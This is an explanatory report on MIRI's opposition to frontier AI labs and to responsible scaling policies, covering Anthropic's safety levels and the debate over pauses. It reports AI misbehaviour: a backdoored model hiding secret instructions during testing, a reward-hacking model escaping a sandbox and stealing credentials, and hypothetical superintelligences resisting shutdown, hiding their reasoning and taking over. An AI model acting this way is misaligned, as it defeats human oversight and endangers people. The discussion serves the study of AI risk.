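# MIRI's Criticism of Frontier AI Labs and Responsible Scaling Policies since 2022

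## What are MIRI, frontier labs and responsible scaling policies?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small American nonprofit concerned with the dangers of artificial intelligence that is smarter than humans. For most of its history it did technical research on how to build such a system without causing a catastrophe. Since 2023 it has argued in public that nobody should be building one, and it has criticised in particular the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

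MIRI wants governments to agree on an internationally enforced, indefinite halt to progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. The companies have instead published rules that require safeguards based on how dangerous their models are. Anthropic calls its rules a responsible scaling policy (RSP), and many people use that name for all such policies.

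### MIRI and the people who speak for it

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, the founders first hoped to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend. It worked on alignment and on building a community of people who cared about it until December 2020, when Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that its latest research push had "largely failed".

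Yudkowsky is still MIRI's best-known voice. Malo Bourgon, formerly chief operating officer, took over from Soares as chief executive in 2023, and Soares became president. Rob Bensinger works on communications. In 2024 MIRI set up a Technical Governance Team to work on the technical side of regulation. Stewart (2024), in *April 2024 Newsletter*, listed the limitations of responsible scaling policies among the first things the team would investigate. MIRI is modest in size, with yearly spending of $5.4 million to $7.7 million between 2019 and 2023 (MIRI, 2024).

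These people often write under their own names, and they don't agree on everything. Bourgon wrote in the strategy update that Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity should not attempt technical alignment until it has found ways to make people smarter. Other staff members were more hopeful about the research. Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research programme at the time, dissented from the update's main decision in a footnote.

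### From private doubt to public opposition

Until 2022, MIRI expressed its pessimism mostly to specialists. Its outreach was aimed at people who might do alignment research, and Yudkowsky's gloomier remarks appeared in long written discussions with other researchers. In one of these discussions, in late 2021, he wrote that he considered the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone.

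Two essays in 2022 brought this view to more readers. Yudkowsky published the first, "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", on 1 April. The title was an April Fool's joke, but he meant the pessimism seriously. A reader who disliked the framing wrote a reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, which summarises the argument: humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a strategy that could plausibly work, so the right thing to do is to maximise the log odds of survival. The log odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of surviving. On this measure, moving from 1% to 2% counts for about as much as moving from 50% to 67%, so someone who thinks the chances are tiny still has a reason to work on improving them. The reader accepted the premises for the sake of argument but objected that "dying with dignity"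 was a demotivating way to think.

The second essay, "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", followed in June. It lists Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems, which would have roughly human breadth of ability, to kill everyone. At the end of 2024, MIRI still recommended it to newcomers as the longer explanation of why AI progress is so dangerous.

In this period MIRI did not have much hope in governments. Bourgon later wrote that an international agreement had seemed so obviously difficult to make and enforce that MIRI, until recently, had much more hope in a technical solution, despite the lack of progress on one. Two things changed this in 2023. The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of MIRI's staff had expected, which left less time for research. Members of the public who heard the argument about extinction also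 took it more seriously than MIRI had expected.

An article in TIME magazine did the most to make MIRI's position public. In late March 2023, an open letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. In the TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, published on 29 March, Yudkowsky (2023) explained why he had not signed. He wrote that six months would be better than nothing, but that the letter was "asking for too little to solve it". He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, enforced by states through an international agreement.

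He also wanted those states to be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the agreement, by airstrike if necessary, and critics focused on this proposal. One reader, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, described it as a call for governments to commit in advance to military strikes, even against nuclear powers. Defenders replied that Yudkowsky was describing how states would enforce a treaty and had not called for any particular strike. According to Stewart, the article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and led to a question at a White House press briefing.

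Two months later, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined hundreds of scientists in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Bourgon cited the statement as one reason MIRI changed course. Another was his invitation to a closed Senate forum in December 2023, which Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking everyone present for their probability of doom.

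Bourgon announced the new strategy on 4 January 2024. MIRI would put policy first, seeking an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Communications would support that work, and research would probably rank below both. If governments were not ready for a halt, they should at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to impose one later. Bourgon thought these efforts very unlikely to succeed, but more likely than any other plan he knew of. Thiergart dissented, arguing that MIRI would do more good over the medium term through research, and that persuading decision-makers inside the labs looked more promising than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

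MIRI's wording became blunter over 2024. In May, Duleba (2024) wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that the objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. By December, MIRI's official position was that an extinction-level catastrophe is "extremely likely" unless governments act together to suspend frontier research.

### How a responsible scaling policy works

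While MIRI was moving towards this demand, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which shared many of MIRI's worries, was working on a proposal that companies might accept straight away. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and in 2023 it was still called ARC Evals. Under its proposal, a company would name in advance the abilities that it could not yet handle safely, and say what it will do if one of its models turns out to have them. According to *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025), by METR's policy director, METR worked out the idea in early 2023 with advisers including Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher.

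Such a promise is an if-then commitment of the form "if a model can do X, we will not proceed without safeguard Y." A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which the safeguard is required. To find out whether a model has reached the threshold, the company runs evaluations, which test what the model can do or tends to do. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) adds two requirements for a good policy. The company must be prepared to pause further development if its safeguards can't keep up with its models' dangerous abilities, and outsiders must be able to check that it keeps its commitments.

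Anthropic published the first such policy, effective 19 September 2023, and thanked ARC Evals for its advice. Anthropic (2023) arranged its promises in AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels the US government uses for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. The levels concern only catastrophes, which Anthropic defined as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

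| Level | Models at this level | What Anthropic promised in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Plainly no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program | Nothing |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be of practical use; Anthropic put its own Claude 2 here | Basic security, rules for users, training the model to refuse harmful requests, tests for signs of ASL-3 |
| ASL-3 | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs that the model can copy itself and survive without human help | Much stronger security, and release only after experts have tried and failed to get dangerous help from the model |
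| ASL-4 | Not yet defined | A definition before Anthropic first trains an ASL-3 model |

For biological weapons, for example, a model reaches the ASL-3 threshold if it would substantially raise the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with what a person could already do with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic judged this by the knowledge a model contains, even if the model is trained not to share it. A thief could cheaply remove a model's trained refusals, so a model counts as ASL-3 if extra training and tools costing less than 1% as much as its original training would make it dangerous.

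Anthropic committed to testing its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. Because a model might cross the danger threshold between two tests, Anthropic designed the tests to give a warning before that point, aiming for a sixfold safety margin in effective compute. A model that barely passed one test should therefore need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous, and it would be tested again after at most a fourfold increase.

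If a model triggers the test, Anthropic needs two sets of safeguards. It must have containment measures in place to train or keep the model. For ASL-3 these are mainly security measures, which should make terrorists or criminal hackers unlikely to steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and allow even a state to do so only at significant expense. It must have deployment measures in place before anyone can use the model, including its own staff. World-class experts must be unable to get seriously useful help with a weapon after trying for at least many dozens of hours on each subject, and automated systems must monitor for misuse.

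Anthropic promised to pause training if the model triggered the biological test before the security was ready, and to check whether the model was really close to ASL-3. If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic could write a new one, amend the policy and resume training. If the model really was close to ASL-3, training would stay paused until the containment measures were in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights immediately, and its leadership would meet to decide whether to delete them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, calls the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

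Anthropic makes all the decisions in this procedure. Its staff run the tests and judge whether an alarm is false, and its board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that Anthropic set up to oversee it. The policy also allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially in an emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would first have to consult governments and make its case in public as far as possible. METR had recommended a similar exception, provided that a company using it openly admitted that its own work was no longer safe. Within weeks, people disagreed about whether such promises amounted to a pause. Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts the notes on safety levels in an appendix.

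METR hoped that conditional promises would suit people on both sides of the argument about AI risk. Someone who expects no dangerous abilities soon gives up nothing by signing, and someone who expects them shortly gets a commitment to stop when they appear. Painter says he has also seen the policies lead managers to hire more security and safety staff, once they see that weak safeguards could delay the next model. But METR expected voluntary commitments to be inadequate for containing the risks, and in October 2023, after complaints from readers, it edited its text to make clear that it did not intend the policies as a substitute for regulation.

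Other companies soon adopted the approach. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The company uses it to grade how dangerous a model is in fields such as cyberattack and biology. The top grades are High and Critical, and each grade carries conditions for release or further development. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework, whose thresholds it calls Critical Capability Levels. That month, at a summit in Seoul, companies began signing a joint commitment to write such policies, and by February 2025 Painter put the number of signatories at up to 20.

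## Why does MIRI say that no scaling of frontier AI is responsible?

Scaling means making AI models more capable, mainly by training them with more computing power. A responsible scaling policy assumes that a company can keep scaling as long as its safeguards keep up. MIRI disagrees because it thinks that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe and that nobody is likely to find out before somebody builds one. It explained its reasons in *The Problem*, an essay written mostly by Bensinger and posted on its website in February 2025, and in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Yudkowsky and Soares published that September.

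The argument in the two texts comes down to five steps:

1. Developers grow modern AI systems by training them. They do not design them, so they don't know how a finished system works inside.
2. Training does not reliably give a system the goals that its developers intend.
3. A superintelligence with other goals would wipe out humanity.
4. Developers could not learn from the first serious failure, because nobody would survive it.
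5. So every technical step toward superintelligence carries an unacceptable risk, whoever takes it.

MIRI also assumes that AI progress will not stop at the human level. It notes that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. The width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain, whereas developers can sometimes give an AI system ten times as much computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips. In 2025 MIRI said it would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if this were still two decades away. *IABIED Book Review* says that people who have seriously considered the subject generally accept this part of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and that the real dispute is about alignment.

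### Growing an AI system

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, and when something goes wrong they can usually find the line responsible. Developers of a modern AI model instead write a learning algorithm, which adjusts the model's weights until the model's output scores well in training. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who did much of the early work on these methods, compared this in an interview to designing the principle of evolution. People design the algorithm but not the complicated network it produces, and they don't understand exactly how that network does what it does.

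Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a young field, are trying to map what goes on inside these networks. MIRI acknowledges some progress but quotes researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind who said in June 2024 that the field was still very far from understanding them. MIRI also thinks better tools would help less than one might hope, because a dangerous system would have no separate part for its dangerous behaviour. The abilities that let it overcome obstacles in a useful project would also let it overcome people who tried to stop it. And if developers keep training a model until its reasoning no longer looks dangerous, the model may learn to hide that reasoning.

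*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares confuse not fully understanding something with not being able to control it. Its examples are markets, which nobody fully understands, and farming, which people did for thousands of years without knowing any biochemistry.

Not understanding how something works inside does not make it dangerous. But a farmer whose crop fails can try again the next year, and the crop is not working against him. MIRI thinks a superintelligence would be an intelligent adversary, and that people would get no second try if it defeated them. The first premise therefore matters mainly because it limits what developers can check. They can't read a model's goals by looking inside it, so they have to judge by its behaviour.

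### What training does to a system's goals

MIRI considers a system to have a "goal" if it keeps acting in ways that bring about a particular outcome, whether or not it has any feelings or desires. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which never goes easy on an opponent and changes its plans at once when the opponent interferes. MIRI thinks any system that can finish long, complicated projects will need the same persistence, and that companies are trying to build such systems because they would be so useful.

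Developers could fail at outer alignment, which means choosing a goal that won't have terrible consequences when a very capable system pursues it to the limit. They could also fail at inner alignment, which means getting the chosen goal into the system at all. Yudkowsky and Soares's book is about inner alignment. They think developers are so far from being able to give an AI system any particular goal that they don't yet need to worry about choosing a bad one.

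*IABIED Book Review* describes a 2022 experiment, not mentioned in the book, that shows the problem on a small scale. Researchers trained an AI on a video game called CoinRun and rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. When they put the coin in random places, the AI still ran to the end of the level and rarely got the coin. "Go to the coin" and "go to the end" had earned the same reward during training, so the rewards could not favour the goal the researchers intended.

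Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and it produced people who liked sweet food and sex, which at the time usually went along with having descendants. People now understand evolution, but they still eat sucralose, which has no calories, and use contraception. The book predicts that a superintelligence would care about things that happened to go along with high scores in training, and that nobody could say in advance what those things would be.

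MIRI can't predict what goals an advanced AI would have, but it is very confident that they wouldn't match human values, because it thinks human values are a tiny fraction of the goals a mind could have. Similarly, someone with a lottery ticket can be almost certain of losing without knowing which number will win.

Critics of the evolution analogy reply that developers have much finer control than natural selection did. Selection could act only on genes, which then had to build a brain, while training adjusts every weight in the network directly. Developers can also find a model's mistakes and retrain it on examples that cover them. The CoinRun researchers, for example, could have moved the coin around during training. Defenders of the analogy answer that access to every weight is little help to someone who doesn't know how to use it. Developers choose only a fairly simple rule for scoring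 the model, often after trying several.

MIRI also replies that good behaviour after training doesn't show that a model shares its developers' goals. In the most important current technique, people rate a model's answers and the developers train it to produce answers that would get high ratings. MIRI compares this to training a tiger not to eat you, which teaches the tiger that certain behaviour has certain results but doesn't make it share your interest in staying alive. A model that behaves well might likewise have learned only which behaviour earns a high rating. Developers can't always rule this out by adding more examples, because no training exercise can include a real opportunity to take over the world.

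Experiments on existing models provide some support for both sides. MIRI cites Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" paper of January 2024, in which a model with secret instructions kept them secret during testing. The researchers had deliberately trained the instructions into the model, so the paper shows that a model can hide a goal, but not whether models acquire hidden goals by accident.

A later Anthropic experiment, reported in September 2026, is closer to what MIRI worries about. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, Anthropic trained a model in an environment where it could exploit weaknesses in the reward system. In cyber evaluations, the model then broke out of a simulated sandbox, stole credentials and attacked infrastructure while trying to complete its task. This controlled test is evidence that flawed rewards can produce bad behaviour well outside the situation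 developers had in mind, but it doesn't show whether better rewards would have prevented that behaviour.

### Why the wrong goals would be fatal

MIRI expects a superintelligence to have a reason to get people out of the way, but not to hate them. It argues that almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running, keeps its present goal and has more resources. People could switch the system off, try to change its goal, or build a rival superintelligence. People might also die as a side effect. If the system built machines that could copy themselves, the waste and heat from its projects might make the Earth uninhabitable within months.

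MIRI explains why people would lose such a conflict by asking readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times normal speed, doing about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI admits that experiments and construction would slow them down, but expects them to plan carefully and get by with few tests, as space probe engineers do. It considers this a minimum estimate of what a superintelligence could do, because a superintelligence would also think better than people do.

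*Book Review*, in the AI publication Transformer, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares don't have a compelling explanation of why humans keep monkeys around, even though eliminating them might serve human aims better. Some economists' reasoning raises a similar doubt. By the principle of comparative advantage, a person who is better than someone else at everything can still gain by trading with them, so a superintelligence might find it worthwhile to keep people.

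MIRI replies that the principle fails when the stronger side can gain more by overpowering the weaker one than by trading with it. After people invented the car, they stopped trading with horses and turned many of the surplus horses into glue. The remaining horses' survival then depended on how much people cared about them.

This answers the economic argument better than it answers the one about monkeys. Monkeys survive partly because some people care about them a little. If training gave a superintelligence even a slight concern for people, it might leave them a small part of its resources and lose almost nothing by doing so. A critic can therefore reject the third premise without assuming that training succeeds completely. MIRI would say that even this much success is unlikely, but that is again a claim about training. Yudkowsky has also argued that human values are fragile, and that a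 mind lacking just one or two of them could create a future we would find worthless. Such a future would be a disaster, but it would not necessarily involve extinction.

Other researchers who fear a loss of control also describe the outcome in less certain terms. Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined its board in September 2026. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he wrote that if people built superintelligence without more robust alignment, he would expect them to lose control of it permanently, and that in that case "most people could die".

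### The first real test

AI developers normally improve their systems by letting them fail, learning from the mistakes and trying again. MIRI thinks this method will stop working when a system becomes able to take over, which is when failure would be most dangerous. A system's behaviour while it is too weak to take over is poor evidence of how it will behave once it can. You won't learn much about whether someone would abuse great power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. Even people of modest intelligence can behave well until they get their chance, and a hostile AI that did the same would pass the same tests as a friendly one.

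In principle, a theory of intelligence could connect the two situations. MIRI thinks nobody is close to having one, and that anyone who had one could only really test it once, on a system able to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task to launching a space probe, running a nuclear reactor safely and securing a computer system, three kinds of engineering in which small mistakes can be ruinous.

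Christiano answered this argument in June 2022 in "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", a response to "AGI Ruin". He agreed that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but argued that they can still learn useful things from experiments and failures before then. He complained that Yudkowsky often conflated having only one critical try with being unable to learn anything useful beforehand.

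The argument over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* centered on a similar point. William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, wrote a critical review of the book. Bensinger answered on the Effective Altruism Forum with *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He objected that MIRI considers present alignment work insufficient, and that critics often misrepresent MIRI as calling the work irrelevant. MacAskill explained himself further in the comments.

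MacAskill thought this made MIRI's confidence harder to justify. If the work helps a little, he asked, how can anyone be sure that all of it together will not be enough? His total included the work that AI systems of roughly human ability could do, and the extra time developers might gain by tightly controlling such systems or making deals with them. Another participant thought the burden was on anyone who considered a global moratorium unnecessary to explain why the work would be enough.

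Among people who take the danger seriously, the most popular answer to MIRI is to use AI systems to help with alignment. They hope that each generation of models will help researchers make the next one safe, so that nobody has to solve the whole problem at once. MIRI calls such plans unsound because the helpers would be systems that nobody had managed to align. Its 2024 paper "Misalignment and Catastrophe" examines the hazards of using such systems for work as complex as alignment research.

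MIRI also doubts that people would recognise a correct solution, because very few experts can tell a good proposal from a fatal one and many people have strong incentives to exaggerate the promise of their own proposals. It gives this as a reason to expect even a well-funded crash programme to fail, and suggests that alignment might take several generations of researchers.

A gradual approach also needs time between generations of AI systems, and MIRI doesn't expect there to be much. It gives the example of the board game Go, where AI took about a year to go from never beating the weakest professionals in a match to never losing to the best. However, Go programs learned by playing huge numbers of games against themselves, and there is no equally convenient way to learn scientific research.

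MacAskill's best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, one year would bring three to five years of progress at present rates. He gives a 10–20% probability to a much larger jump. At his central estimate, researchers would have to work very fast, but they might still be able to study one system before the next arrived.

### Why a careful company would not be careful enough

If the first four premises are true, it hardly matters which company builds superintelligence first. MIRI says that the right people do not need to build it before the wrong people do, because everyone dies whether the builder is a company or an army, a democracy or a dictatorship. Unlike an ordinary weapon, a superintelligence that its builders can't direct gives them nothing they can use.

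Suppose, to use made-up figures, that a careless company would have a 95% chance of causing extinction and a careful one a 90% chance. The careful company would be slightly safer, but that would be a poor reason to let it go ahead. If the figures were instead 20% and 5%, caution would remove three quarters of the danger, and anyone who expected a careless rival to build a superintelligence anyway would have a serious reason to want the careful company ahead. MIRI's argument against the careful labs works only if the true figures are more like the first pair.

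The argument applies to these labs because they are trying to build superintelligence. In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast (Bateman and Soares, 2025), Soares said that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI set out to build AI that could outdo any human at every mental task, rather than chatbots. When his host suggested that many people regard the labs' talk of this goal as publicity, Soares said that he took it seriously.

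MIRI adds that the labs have not acted as though the problem were as hard as they admit. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on aligning superintelligence and said that existing techniques would not be enough. Ten months later it disbanded the team after a wave of resignations. Jan Leike, who had led the team, said that OpenAI had been cutting corners on safety. MIRI thinks that the industry's efforts often serve as a "fig leaf to ward off regulation". Its main argument doesn't depend on this charge, because an entirely sincere company would face the same technical problem.

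The next AI model will probably not be a superintelligence, so the case against building a superintelligence does not by itself rule out scaling up the next model. MIRI opposes that scaling too because it says that nobody can predict the point of no return, and that AI systems which improve AI research could carry the field past it quickly. It also expects the economy to depend more on AI over time, which will make it more expensive to stop. MIRI concludes that a policy of waiting to see is probably not survivable. Soares took much the same position when he judged the companies' safety policies in 2023.

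MacAskill accepts that the danger is serious but does not conclude that scaling to the next model would be irresponsible. He has called the current situation crazy and wants society to be able to slow AI down later. But he leans, with admitted uncertainty, towards thinking that slightly faster progress now would be mildly good. Progress that starts sooner, while computing power is scarcer, should spread the most dangerous period over a longer time, and people would recognise the problem earlier. So whether the next training run is responsible depends on how it affects later runs, as well as on what the next model can do.

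Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is less sympathetic. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that some of the least sensible voices on AI risk had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and that they "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them". MIRI can reply that the evidence he wants, a superintelligence behaving badly, would come too late to be useful.

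That reply is reasonable, but it makes the case depend entirely on the theoretical argument, which disappointed several reviewers who cared about the danger. Collier's review in Asterisk, *More Was Possible*, found "premises that aren't fully explained". *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes expecting a detailed account of how modern systems work and why current safety efforts are likely to fail, but not finding one.

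Buck Shlegeris, who works on keeping untrustworthy AI systems under control at Redwood Research, made the criticism more precise in an exchange with Bensinger. Bensinger had conceded that he had misread MacAskill, who seemed to agree with MIRI on practical points such as monitoring computing power and perhaps slowing AI down. He wrote that these points mattered far more to MIRI than whether the risk was 20–50% or higher. Shlegeris, who also thinks the danger is serious, agreed that such weaker claims matter most for decisions. But he replied that Yudkowsky and Soares had built their book around a much stronger claim, that superintelligence is overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone, and had failed to justify it.

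Bensinger's position is a reasonable argument that governments should be able to slow AI down, but it is less useful against a company that claims to be careful. If the risk is 20%, careful work could plausibly remove much of it, so Anthropic's case for scaling responsibly is at least worth discussing.

### What probabilities people have stated

These estimates differ in the event they describe, their time frame and their assumptions about governments, but people often compare them as though they measured the same thing.

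Soares gave the most recent estimate, putting the probability that AI would cause human extinction within a decade above 50%. IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* reported on an interview, published on 21 October 2026, in which he told Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, that he had stopped saving for retirement. Mint's *‘I don't save for retirement now’* quoted him as saying that "we probably don't have a decade on the clock". He also said that he didn't think extinction was inevitable and that governments could still prevent it.

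A month earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had written that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans was ">10% within the next decade". He was supporting Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned in protest. Hubinger believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. The estimate was his own, not the company's, and he later added that the risk from existing models was low.

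| Who | When | Figure | What it is a probability of | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, then at OpenAI | August 2023 | 10–90% | An extinction-level catastrophe from superintelligence | MIRI |
| MIRI's research leadership | 2025 | Over 90% | Human extinction, unless governments soon take aggressive action | MIRI |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2025 | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | Axios |
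| William MacAskill | After the book came out | 1–10% | An existential catastrophe from AI, depending on the definition | *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI killing all humans within ten years | Axios |
| Nate Soares, MIRI | October 2026 | Over 50% | AI causing human extinction within ten years | IBTimes UK |

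MIRI's figure and Soares's are compatible because MIRI's has no time limit and assumes that governments don't act, whereas Soares's covers ten years and allows for government action. Amodei's figure might include catastrophes that leave most people alive, so it doesn't mean that he fears extinction more than Hubinger does. Hinton's own figures vary widely. He has spoken of a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity in twenty years, and in April 2024 he put "the existential threat" above 50%.

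Axios remarked of such estimates that few people would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. By that standard, nearly every figure in the table is unacceptable, including those from people who work at Anthropic. The more important difference between MIRI and these researchers is that they think patient work on successive models could lower the risk, while MIRI thinks it could not, at least at close to the present speed.

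### Which facts would settle it

Four disagreements about facts matter most to whether the conclusion follows:

- **Does alignment work on weaker systems carry over to stronger ones?** MIRI's case is strong if methods that look reliable on one generation of models keep failing on the next. If researchers could predict in advance how a more capable model would behave, and kept being right, its case would be much weaker.
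- **How long would it take to get from roughly human ability to superintelligence?** If it took weeks, a company would have almost no chance to correct its mistakes. Several years would allow the gradual approach that MacAskill and others prefer.
- **Can people check alignment research done by AI systems they don't trust?** If they can, the systems that create the danger could also provide most of the labour for reducing it.
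- **How good does alignment have to be?** People might survive a superintelligence that had only a slight concern for them. MIRI expects not even that much.

MIRI doesn't need to be right about all four. If the change came within weeks and alignment methods didn't carry over, the quality of a company's safeguards would make little difference, and a policy that let the company continue would be a mistake even if the company kept every promise in it. If the change took years and people could check the AI systems' work, a careful company might greatly reduce the risk, and it would make sense to ask whether a particular policy was strict enough.

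Experiments on current models can provide some evidence on the first and third questions. The second is hard to answer before the change begins, and by then a company would have little time to act on the answer.

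## Is a responsible scaling policy a kind of pause?

A company with a responsible scaling policy promises to stop under certain conditions, whereas MIRI wants every company to stop now. In October 2023, a few weeks after Anthropic published its policy, people who shared many of MIRI's worries began to argue about how different these positions are and whether campaigning for such policies makes a halt more or less likely.

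Most of the argument took place on LessWrong, a discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded. LessWrong's *Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023), an index of posts on the subject, begins with five from that month. Three defend the policies, one attacks them, and one is a dialogue between two people with mixed views. None of the writers worked at MIRI at the time. Soares published his assessment of the policies on MIRI's website at the end of the month, and he liked more about them than one might expect from MIRI's general position.

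### Hubinger's plan

When Evan Hubinger wrote *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), he was a research scientist at Anthropic and had helped draft its responsible scaling policy. He had previously spent three years as a research fellow at MIRI. He welcomed the campaign for a pause because it built public support for regulation, but complained that the campaigners had no clear policy. He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, and should ask companies and governments to put that condition into a responsible scaling policy.

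He described one way in which this could go well:

1. Companies promise to stop scaling when their models reach certain dangerous abilities, and to resume only after meeting set targets for safety and security.
2. Governments turn these promises into law for every company.
3. Before any model could plausibly take over, researchers work out how to test whether developers understand a model well enough to rule out hidden hostile goals.
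4. Governments make it compulsory to pass that test.
5. Companies that can't pass it stay blocked, and move people and money from scaling into research on how models work.

Hubinger thought companies would accept this more readily than an immediate pause, because they would risk possible future profits but keep their present ones. He added that advocates of open-source AI could keep releasing any model below the threshold. He also expected each success to make the next one easier, just as American presidents gain influence when Congress passes their bills. He thought that if 80% of companies had committed voluntarily, governments would have little trouble imposing the same rules on the rest.

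The plan depends on researchers inventing the test of understanding in time. Hubinger was confident that companies could already measure what a model is able to do, a claim other researchers immediately disputed. But he said that nobody knew how to test what a model would try to do if it had the chance, and he wanted companies to leave an explicit gap in their policies for such a test.

One commenter feared that demanding concrete rules would lead companies to measure whatever was easy to measure. The commenter had seen this happen in neuroscience, where researchers have run many experiments on attention, recording reaction times and brain activity, but still admit informally that they don't know what attention is. Hubinger replied that every account of how AI could go well has to assume a solution to some unsolved problem, and he invited critics to offer a better account.

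That is a fair reply to anyone whose own plan lets scaling continue, but it is weaker against MIRI, since nobody needs a test of understanding while a halt lasts. MIRI has to assume that governments will agree on a halt and enforce it, which Hubinger didn't think was realistic yet.

### Does a pause need an end date?

Several readers defended leaving the end of a pause vague. One wrote that developers should resume when scientists have a much clearer idea of how to build general AI without a large risk of extinction, and that the end has to stay vague because nobody can turn that into a benchmark yet. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter asking for a six-month pause, objected to the presumption that a pause would be temporary. He wanted outsiders to decide when it ended, because a company deciding for itself would face the same competitive pressure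 that had made it scale.

Another commenter defended the letter by arguing that nobody's intuition is good enough to put the risk of extinction below 1% for each tenfold increase in computing power. The commenter calculated that a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

Hubinger answered that he would be very surprised if the next generation of models posed a substantial risk of extinction. If it did, he thought people had mostly lost already, because no government was close to having the necessary rules. He preferred to target later generations, because companies would be more willing to accept restrictions on them. The commenter agreed that the next generation was unlikely to be so dangerous, but still wanted a moratorium until governments had adopted acceptable policies internationally.

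Hubinger recognised that some people want a stop, with no condition for resuming, rather than a pause, and he sympathised with them. He thought the best way to achieve a full stop was through responsible scaling policies with thresholds that are essentially impossible to meet. MIRI's indefinite halt is closer to a stop in his sense, so the title of his post does not address MIRI's main demand. His disagreement with MIRI was about which route would get governments to act.

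### Two defenders who would have preferred a worldwide pause

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had spent several months trying to get companies to adopt these policies. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. In an essay called "We're Not Ready", he wrote that the world would pause now if it were all up to him. If people built very advanced AI soon and on roughly the present course, he put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something about as bad, between 10% and 90%.

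His ideal pause would have covered general improvements in AI ability, the algorithms behind them, and the production of the most useful chips. It would end when scientists could see how to go a little further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and resume before anyone went beyond that point. He thought the world might reasonably spend decades in a series of such pauses. This proposal is close to what MIRI asks for.

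Karnofsky doubted that campaigners would get it. He worried that they would get a partial pause instead, and that it might make things worse:

- Some countries might pause while researchers moved to others.
- A government might ban large training runs and leave chips and algorithms alone. When the ban ended, progress could be much faster than before, and people might feel that the campaigners had cried wolf.
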